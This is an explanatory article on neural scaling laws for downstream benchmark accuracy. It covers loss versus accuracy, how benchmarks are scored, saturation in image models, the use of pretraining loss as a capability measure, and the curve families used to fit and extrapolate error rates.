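# Scaling laws for downstream task accuracy, and the problem of broken and non-monotonic curves

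## What is a neural scaling law, and what is downstream accuracy?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. To find one, researchers train a series of small models, measure each one's performance and fit a curve to the measurements. They then use the curve to forecast the performance of a larger model, often one so expensive that its builders can train it only once.

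The best-known scaling laws forecast training loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Users care more about whether a model answers questions correctly, writes programs that run or recognises what is in a photograph. Downstream accuracy is the usual measure of these abilities, and newer research tries to fit scaling laws to it.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.25 gives 1.39, and 1 gives 0. The training loss L is the average of these values over a large amount of text. It is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm, and lower is better.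 An average loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e^(−2.0), or about 13.5%, for the right token.

Ideally, we would measure the loss on text the model has never seen. For large language models, the difference between this and the training loss hardly matters. As *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) explains in a footnote, training uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains, so the model is always predicting new text.

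Scaling laws relate L to three quantities: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation C ≈ 6ND. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how each parameter should then change takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about 6 per parameter per token. The approximation suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs fewer operations than its full size suggests.

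GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Its token-to-parameter ratio, D/N, was 1.7. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20. The ratio has its own name because the same compute, C, can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot.

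### The power law with a limit

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Loss cannot follow a pure power law for ever, since that would take it to zero, and no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The usual formula therefore adds a limit:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute is used. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), under plausible assumptions E estimates the entropy of the data, or the text's inherent unpredictability, and L − E approximates the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

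With the invented but realistic values E = 1.8, A = 400 and α = 0.15, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss.

| Compute C (FLOPs) | Reducible loss L − E | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 10^20 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 10^22 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 10^24 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, so the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The raw loss L looks nearly straight at first, then flattens towards 1.8. On the same axes, a straight line through the raw losses in only the first two rows has a slope of −0.036 and forecasts a loss of 1.58 at 10^24 FLOPs, which is impossible because no model can go below 1.8.

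The same thing happens with real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with and without the limit. Leaving it out changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Subtracting E first and fitting a line to what is left works only if E is known very accurately. In the last row of the table above, an error of 0.05 in E would change the reducible loss by half.

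It is less clear why the loss should follow a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) treats this as an unanswered question and says that the explanations for some other error measures apply poorly to cross-entropy.

### Separate terms for model size and data

A formula in C alone cannot distinguish a large model trained briefly from a small one trained at length. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and gave size and data a term each:

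L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the loss due to the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the finite amount of training. The constants A and α here differ from those in the compute formula.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They obtained

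L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, so L ≈ 1.97. Gopher, an earlier model, used about the same compute but was too big for its training data, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.050, but its data term is 0.132, so L ≈ 2.00.

Minimising the formula for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND gives the best split between parameters and tokens, which is around 20 tokens per parameter with the corrected constants. Along this best split, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−0.178), so the formula in N and D reduces to the power law in C. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to rounding and a fitting program that stopped too early. Rounding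 β from 0.2849 to 0.28 shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Training a model on twenty tokens per parameter uses the least compute to reach a given loss. Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards.

### Early history

The power law with a limit is older than large language models. In *Learning Curves* (1994), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories modelled a classifier's test error as a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples. They needed to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training on all 60,000 examples. From three smaller runs, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the older network, and the full run confirmed this.

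Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Theory had mostly suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell much more slowly than predicted. A better network design lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope. They also sketched the full learning curve, which starts flat while the model can only guess, then follows the power law, and finally flattens again at the irreducible error.

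Kaplan and colleagues extended scaling laws to large language models in 2020 and found trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formulas had no limit term, and doubling the model size N multiplied the loss by 0.95. They advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing model size and tokens in equal proportion. They argued that the earlier study had underestimated how well short training runs perform, because it used losses from partway through longer runs, whose settings were not suited to stopping early.

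### Upstream and downstream performance

Upstream performance is performance on the model's pretraining objective, which for a language model means the loss on text. Downstream performance is performance on a separate task, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the fraction of questions the model gets right, and the error rate is 1 minus the accuracy. Many scaling studies plot the error rate because, like loss, it falls as models improve.

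How much help the model gets with the task makes a difference. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the usual terms:

- In zero-shot testing the model sees an instruction and the question, with no worked examples.
- In few-shot testing the prompt also contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests, and the parameters stay as they are.
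- In fine-tuned testing the developers first train the model further on examples of the task, often thousands of them, which does change its parameters.

GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with no examples in its prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. In image classification, "10-shot" instead means that researchers use ten labelled pictures per class to fit a simple classifier on top of the pretrained network.

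The floor for accuracy is the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and 0.1% on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark with 1,000 classes. When Hestness and colleagues trained networks on fewer than about 25 ImageNet pictures per class, the networks did little better than chance. The ceiling is the highest achievable accuracy, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong or some questions are ambiguous.

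### How benchmarks score an answer

Evaluators often score a multiple-choice benchmark without having the model write an answer. They calculate the probability the model gives to each listed answer and count the most probable one as its choice. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below 1. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probability 0.3 each and another has four tokens with probability 0.5 each. The short answer wins by 0.09 to 0.0625, although the model gave each token of the long one a higher probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the common remedies, such as dividing the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens or bytes.

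Accuracy also depends on how the question is laid out. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the evaluator scores the full text of each one as a continuation of the question. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options, and the model only has to give the correct letter a higher probability than the others. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian language models under two setups that differed in format, length correction and a few other choices. The two rankings were largely reversed, with the top model in one at the bottom of the other, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

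Where the model has to produce its own answer, the simplest rule is exact match: the answer counts only if it is identical to the reference. This works for a number or a name. It fails for computer code, since countless different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore ran each program against a set of tests and reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it they generated n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

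pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

If 10 of 200 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. Codex, the model in that study, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Many scaling studies report an average over tasks. Brown and colleagues averaged 42 benchmarks but warned readers not to treat the result as a rigorous benchmark in itself. Because chance levels differ between tasks, a common correction replaces each accuracy y with (y − b)/(1 − b), where b is the chance level, so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Accuracies of 40% with four options and 60% with two options both become 0.2. Qian and colleagues distinguish a plain mean over tasks from a mean over task categories, which stops a category with many tests from dominating the average.

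### Fitting, extrapolating and RMSLE

A scaling curve can fit the measured points closely and still extrapolate poorly to models or datasets larger than any used in the fit. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) give an example in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They pretrained an image model on up to 500 million examples, measured its 10-shot error rate on ImageNet, and fitted power laws that approach a limit. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 were nearly identical over the measured range, and the best fit had an exponent of −0.24. But an exponent of −0.40 best predicted the error rate on runs with one to two billion examples, which they had left out of the fit. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for a scaling law, and the law's prediction error on larger held-out runs is the fairer test.

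The usual measure of that error is the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE. For n held-out points with true values y and predicted values ŷ,

RMSLE = √( (1/n) · Σ (ln y − ln ŷ)² )

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) to test its formula for curves that bend from one slope to another. Because it compares logarithms, RMSLE measures relative error. Predicting 1.0 when the truth is 0.99 gives about 0.01, as does predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0.099. An RMSLE of 0.01 therefore means that forecasts are typically off by about 1% of the true value. A miss of one percentage point gives an RMSLE of 0.02 if the forecast is 51% and the true error rate is 50%, but 0.69 if the forecast is 2% and the true rate is 1%.

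## Why predict benchmark accuracy when training loss is easier to predict?

Training loss is easy to forecast because it falls smoothly as compute grows and, as an average over a very large number of tokens, has little random noise. Benchmark accuracy is usually measured on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so it is noisier, and its curve can stay flat, jump or reverse. Researchers still try to forecast accuracy because loss is hard to interpret on its own and hard to compare between models, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

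### What a loss value leaves out

The corrected Chinchilla formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00 and Chinchilla's at about 1.97. Nobody could tell from this 0.03-nat gap how many more exam questions Chinchilla would get right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67.6% for Chinchilla and 60.0% for Gopher.

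As Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. It gives every token equal weight, while the answer to a benchmark question may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives to the right result rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to do the calculations, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0005 nats.

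Losses are also hard to compare between models, because loss is an average per token and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 1,200 nats. If one model's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) produces 1,200 tokens and the other's produces 1,500, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8 nats. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, because the character count does not depend on the tokenizer.

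Loss does not help in comparing models trained on different text, because a model does better on validation text that resembles its training data, whether or not it is more capable in general. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better model designs. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year. Since the training text varied, they could not rank the models by loss on a fixed dataset, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold.

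Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. Developers now follow pretraining with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

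People who use forecasts often need to know about one particular ability. Before it pays for a training run, a company building a coding assistant wants to know whether the next model will write working programs. A safety evaluator needs tests and safeguards in place by the time a model can carry out cyberattacks. A forecast that the loss will fall by 0.05 helps neither unless they also know how that fall affects the ability they care about.

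### Saturation in image models

Developers could focus solely on improving the pretraining objective if better upstream performance always brought a proportionate downstream gain. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it does in image classifiers, measuring upstream performance by accuracy on the pretraining categories, not loss.

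Abnar and colleagues gathered more than 4,800 experiments that other researchers had run for other purposes. The models had between ten million and ten billion parameters, and included 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets. Each had learned to classify images from either JFT (303 million images in 18,000 classes) or ImageNet21K (14 million images in 21,000 classes). The 25 downstream tasks used images ranging from everyday photographs to satellite pictures and medical images. For the few-shot tests, they replaced the network's last layer with a linear classifier fitted to between 1 and 25 labelled images per class.

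As upstream accuracy rose, downstream accuracy rose more and more slowly. On most tasks it was heading for a value well below 100%, and on several it had stopped improving within the range of the experiments. Abnar and colleagues described the relationship with a power law that has a limit:

e_DS = k·(e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_DS and e_US are the downstream and upstream error rates, k and α are constants for the task, and e_IR is the downstream error that would remain if the upstream error fell to zero. The saturation value is 1 − e_IR. The table uses the invented values k = 0.8, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.10.

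| Upstream accuracy | Downstream accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.8% | |
| 40% | 61.2% | 22.4 points |
| 60% | 77.2% | 16.0 points |
| 80% | 86.8% | 9.6 points |
| 100% | 90.0% | 3.2 points |

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found a linear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and downstream accuracy after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1−p)). Abnar and colleagues still found a curve after the same transformation. They suspected that the earlier study had covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show it.

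The saturation value differs from the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling is the same for every model, but e_IR changed with the pretraining dataset and fell when the classifier had more labelled examples, so the limit depends partly on how well the pretraining suits the task. When the limit is extrapolated to perfect upstream accuracy, it is also optimistic, because JFT and ImageNet21K contain ambiguous pictures and no model will reach zero upstream error.

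Models with the same upstream accuracy often had very different downstream accuracies, so Abnar and colleagues fitted their curve to the upper edge of the cloud of points, known as its convex hull. Every point on this edge is achievable. If one classifier has upstream and downstream accuracies of 40% and 60%, and another has 60% and 70%, tossing a fair coin for each picture to decide which one to use gives 50% and 65%. Adding mediocre models does not move the edge, although it would pull down a curve fitted to all the points. When Abnar and colleagues held out the models with the highest upstream accuracy, the curve fitted to the edge had about a tenth of the prediction error of one fitted to every point. However, the edge curve predicts the downstream accuracy of the best model at a given upstream accuracy, and a developer's next model may fall well below that.

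The collected models differed in many ways, so Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They varied the size of a Vision Transformer from 9 million to 324 million parameters, the share of JFT it trained on from 2% to 100%, and the number of passes through the data from 7 to 21. For each downstream task, all three changes moved the models along the same curve of downstream against upstream accuracy. Model size, data and training time therefore added almost nothing to the prediction of downstream accuracy once upstream accuracy was known. The scatter among the collected models came from differences in architecture and in hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

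Some tasks, such as recognising tissue types in microscope images of colorectal cancer and land use in aerial photographs, levelled off much earlier than others. To find out why, Abnar and colleagues trained their few-shot classifiers on features from different layers of the same network. For ImageNet, which resembles the pretraining data, the last layers gave the best features. For the tissue images, the fifth or sixth layer gave better features than the last layers. The later layers had learned fine distinctions that were useful for the pretraining categories but not for telling tissues apart. More pretraining of the same kind would mostly refine those distinctions.

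### When better downstream accuracy means worse upstream accuracy

Besides saturation, where upstream gains stop improving downstream accuracy, Abnar and colleagues found settings in which the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. They followed up an observation by Zhai and colleagues, also from 2021, about the network's head, the final layer that turns its features into a score for each pretraining category.

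They varied the weight decay on the head, a penalty that pulls its parameters towards zero, and kept it at 0.01 on the rest of the network. As the penalty grew stronger, upstream accuracy rose and then fell. On many downstream tasks, accuracy kept rising after upstream accuracy had begun to fall. The effect was larger with one labelled picture per class than with twenty, and longer pretraining did not remove it. Lowering the head's learning rate, so that it changed more slowly than the other layers, had a similar effect.

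The likely explanation is that the few-shot test discards the head, and its classifier uses the layers below. A strong penalty makes the head hold less of what the network has learned, so those layers must hold more. Consistent with this, as the penalty grew, the parameters in the head shrank, while those in the layers just below it grew and those layers separated the pretraining categories more clearly.

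No single setting was best for every task, because tasks that resembled the pretraining data benefited from a strong penalty and tasks unlike it did not need one. A developer who chose among these models by upstream accuracy would have picked the wrong one for many uses. Abnar and colleagues studied only supervised image classification and left language for later work. Language models normally keep their final layer when they answer benchmark questions, so this conflict need not arise for them.

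### The case for loss

There is evidence that language models with equal loss have equal capabilities, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) and reports that it holds across changes in model size, hyperparameters, architecture and even the tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues call it the perplexity-capability correspondence. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so ranking models by perplexity is the same as ranking them by loss.

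This resembles the controlled experiments on images, where changes in size, data and training time all moved models along one curve. The two findings differ on hyperparameters, which scattered the image models widely. Part of the difference may arise because upstream accuracy in the image experiments depended on the head, a layer that the downstream classifiers did not use.

If the correspondence holds, researchers can compare model designs by loss alone, which makes very small experiments worthwhile. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU. Models of that size would do little better than guessing on many benchmarks, so researchers can still use loss to tell a good design from a bad one when accuracy would hardly differ.

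Fitting a scaling law takes care even when it predicts loss, because small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. A rough one appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate one took 256. Tuning on this scale would be harder if every comparison relied on noisy benchmark scores.

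They then used the approach to study where to place normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, in a transformer, the standard design for language models. They concluded that placing these layers before the main operations works better as models grow. They assume that a lower loss corresponds to a more capable model, so their success with loss is not further evidence for that correspondence. They also limit the method to research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed, which excludes Patel and Han's question about data.

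The correspondence between loss and accuracy implies that two models with a loss of 2.1 should do equally well on a benchmark, but it doesn't determine whether they will score 40% or 70%. To predict the score, researchers have to measure accuracy at several losses and fit a second curve, an approach known as two-stage prediction. The choice of validation text also matters, because it can change which of two models has the lower loss.

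### Loss and ability in the largest models

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that pretraining builds a general predictor of text and that later methods mostly use the intelligence already in it. If so, improvements in loss should be a good guide to improvements in ability.

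OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The Chinese news site DoNews, in an article by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different levels:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
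| about 0.76 | Solving a series of long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

As the loss fell from the first level to 0.76, the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Those two figures would not lead anyone to expect a change from fluent conversation to new mathematics. OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses after seeing what the models could do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

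Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of this code. If it is 0.40, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the reducible loss, but if it is 0.65, the same fall removed 58% and the models are much closer to that limit. 杨 lists this among the limitations that Pachocki acknowledges, because a small decrease near the limit could bring a large gain in ability.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the AI evaluation organisation METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

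Although the loss began to improve seven times as fast, broad measures of ability showed no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR followed up in December with a hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a task. The break could also be partly a measurement artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small.

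The opposite happened in the years before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

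Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight reasoning models improve at a fixed pretraining loss, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same loss, the score rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov calculated the loss on code, web pages or a mixture of pretraining data. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would therefore have missed about half of the improvement in open-weight models. The result may not apply to the leading closed models.

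## Why does a plain power law fit accuracy badly?

A power law with a limit describes training loss well over many orders of magnitude. Benchmark error follows the same law only after models score well above chance. Below that point, guessing caps the error at chance level, which gives the curve a shape that no power law has. Accuracy measurements are also noisy, and nobody knows the exact ceiling, so a curve can pass close to every measured point and still forecast badly.

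### Three stages of an error curve

As the amount of training data grows, a classifier's error rate typically goes through three stages. At first it stays near chance. Then it falls rapidly, but not yet as a power law. Finally, the excess error, the part above the limiting error ε∞, follows a power law. The invented figures below assume a limiting error of 5% and a test with four options per question, so guessing gives an error of 75%.

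| Scale x | Error | Excess over the 5% limit | Excess divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 69.3 points | |
| 10^2 | 68.6% | 63.6 points | 1.09 |
| 10^4 | 40.0% | 35.0 points | 1.8 |
| 10^6 | 11.4% | 6.4 points | 5.5 |
| 10^8 | 5.7% | 0.7 points | 9.2 |

In a power law with an exponent of −0.5, every hundredfold increase in scale would divide the excess by 10. Here the divisor starts near 1 and gets close to 10 only in the last row. Loss also has a chance plateau, at about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but even a tiny language model drops below it almost immediately by learning which words are common.

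### Four families of curves

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compare four families of curves, M1 to M4. In the table, ε is the error rate, ε0 is the error from guessing, c is a negative exponent, and β, γ, d and α are constants. Later work uses the label M3 for two different formulas, so the table includes both.

| Family | Formula | Flat at chance? | Flat at a limit? | Can steepen on linear axes? |
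|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ε = βx^c | no | no | no |
| M2 | ε = ε∞ + βx^c | no | yes | no |
| M3, shift in 1/x | ε = β(1/x + γ)^(−c) | no | yes | no |
| M3, shift in x | ε = ε∞ + β(x + d)^c | yes | yes | no |
| M4 | (ε − ε∞)/(ε0 − ε)^α = βx^c | yes | yes | yes |

M1 is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and whether it forecasts too high or too low depends on where the measurements lie. A line through the second and third rows of the invented data forecasts an error of 23.3% at x = 10^6, about twice the true value. A line through the third and fourth rows forecasts 3.2% at x = 10^8, which is below the limit.

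M2 can flatten at large scale, but as scale decreases, its predicted error keeps rising and eventually passes 100%. On logarithmic axes, M2 cannot get steeper as x grows, but a measured curve does as it leaves the chance plateau. If the measured points lie on the steepening part, the best M2 fit is a straight line with a limit of zero, which is the same as M1. This probably happened on a bird-recognition task in the 72-task image benchmark, where Caballero and colleagues list identical extrapolation errors for M1 and M2 on all six networks.

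The first version of M3 comes from machine translation. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) wanted a formula in which the loss approaches a constant as the amount of data, x, grows, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/x. The formula's constant γ reflects the model's size. While 1/x is much larger than γ, data is the bottleneck, and in their experiments the loss fell roughly as x^(−1/4). Once 1/x is much smaller than γ, only a larger model helps much. The formula suits a loss, but it doesn't level off at chance for small x, because 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks.

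The second version adds the constant to x. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, plotted ImageNet error against compute and found a power law over more than two orders of magnitude, with the curve flattening at both ends. An untrained model still gets some answers right, so they added d to compute. The predicted error at zero compute is βd^c + ε∞, which is finite and can match the error rate of random guessing.

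This formula can forecast well. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) applied it to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They fitted it to runs on up to 3 billion image-caption pairs and forecast 79.6% zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for a run on 12.8 billion. The measured accuracy was 79.2%, inside their 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. However, that run repeated its data about nine times, while the forecast assumed little repetition.

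On ordinary linear axes, M1, M2 and both versions of M3 are steepest at the smallest scale, so each extra example helps less than the one before. Caballero and colleagues prove this for M1 to M3 by showing that the second derivative never changes sign. The plateau in the shifted version therefore comes partly from the logarithmic axis. None of these formulas can describe progress that starts slowly and then speeds up, as it does on some arithmetic tests.

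### How M4 follows from its requirements

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built M4 from three requirements.

The first is an S-shaped curve that runs from the guessing error to the limiting error. A weighted average of the two does this:

ε = [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))]·ε0 + [1/(1 + γ(x))]·ε∞

Here γ(x) goes to infinity as x approaches zero, which puts all the weight on ε0, and goes to zero as x grows, which puts all the weight on ε∞.

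The second requirement is a power law at large scale. Choosing γ(x) = βx^c meets it. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(x) and rearranging gives

(ε − ε∞)/(ε0 − ε) = βx^c

Far from chance, the denominator hardly changes, so the excess error falls as x^c. The invented data above follow this formula with β = 100 and c = −0.5.

The third requirement is that the family should include every M2 curve, so that nothing is lost when all the measurements already lie in the power-law stage. Raising the denominator to a power α achieves this:

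(ε − ε∞)/(ε0 − ε)^α = βx^c

With α = 0, the denominator is 1 and the formula becomes M2. When α is above zero, the numerator is nearly constant for small x, so the gain over guessing, ε0 − ε, grows as x^(−c/α). If −c is larger than α, this exponent exceeds 1, so progress speeds up before it slows down, even on linear axes.

The extra constant, α, improves forecasts. On 10-shot ImageNet, leaving it out raised the extrapolation error for all six networks, by factors of 1.6 to 4.4. M4 still cannot describe a curve that reverses direction, because its formula gives exactly one value of x for any error rate, so the curve can never return to an earlier error rate.

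To test the families on a problem with a known answer, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues invented a simple classification task. They drew points at random from the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions and labelled each point according to which side of a plane through the centre it lay on. They then flipped 20% of the labels at random. Even a classifier that finds the exact plane gets those 20% wrong, so ε∞ is 0.2, while guessing gives an error of 0.5.

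They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on increasing numbers of points and fitted each family to the error rates above a chosen minimum data size. The error rate has a known limit of 0.2, so a correct forecast forms a straight line on logarithmic axes once 0.2 is subtracted. M2 produced a straight line only when they fitted it to measurements from the power-law stage alone. M4 produced one with every minimum data size they tried.

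In a real problem, it is hard to decide which smaller runs to exclude from the fit, because checking whether the excess error has become a power law requires knowing the limit that the error approaches. Setting the cutoff too low keeps points that distort the fit, and setting it too high leaves few points, all from expensive runs.

The advantage of M4 over M2 should therefore depend on whether the data include the early stages, and results on language mostly agree. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues forecast the loss of five language models, M2 and M4 did about equally well. On ten few-shot language tests, M4 beat M2 overall, but Bansal and colleagues' version of M3 did as well as M4, even though M3 has no chance plateau. Noisy learning curves on these tests may have blurred the comparison. In most of these experiments, the held-out points reached only twice the scale of the fitted ones, so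 they are weak evidence about forecasts a hundred times further out.

### Why a good fit can be a bad forecast

A power law can also mislead when the measurements appear to follow one. For ViT/B/16, the Vision Transformer image model in the first section, an M2 curve with an exponent of −0.24 fitted the measurements best, but one with an exponent of −0.40 gave the best forecasts.

This can happen because the exponent and the limit compensate for each other. Raising the assumed limit shrinks the excess error at every point, but it shrinks the small excesses at the right-hand end by a larger proportion. The remaining excess therefore falls more steeply, and the fit needs a steeper exponent. These two invented M2 curves agree exactly at 50 million and 500 million examples:

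| Training examples | Exponent −0.24, limit 12.5% | Exponent −0.40, limit 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 158 million | 44.7% | 43.9% |
| 500 million | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 5 billion | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| 50 billion | 20.6% | 26.9% |

The two curves never differ by more than about 0.8 points within the measured range, but at 50 billion examples they differ by more than six. The curve with the steeper exponent has the higher error there because its limit is higher. The exponent alone is therefore a poor guide to which design will perform best at large scale. The best fit for ViT/B/16 was too optimistic.

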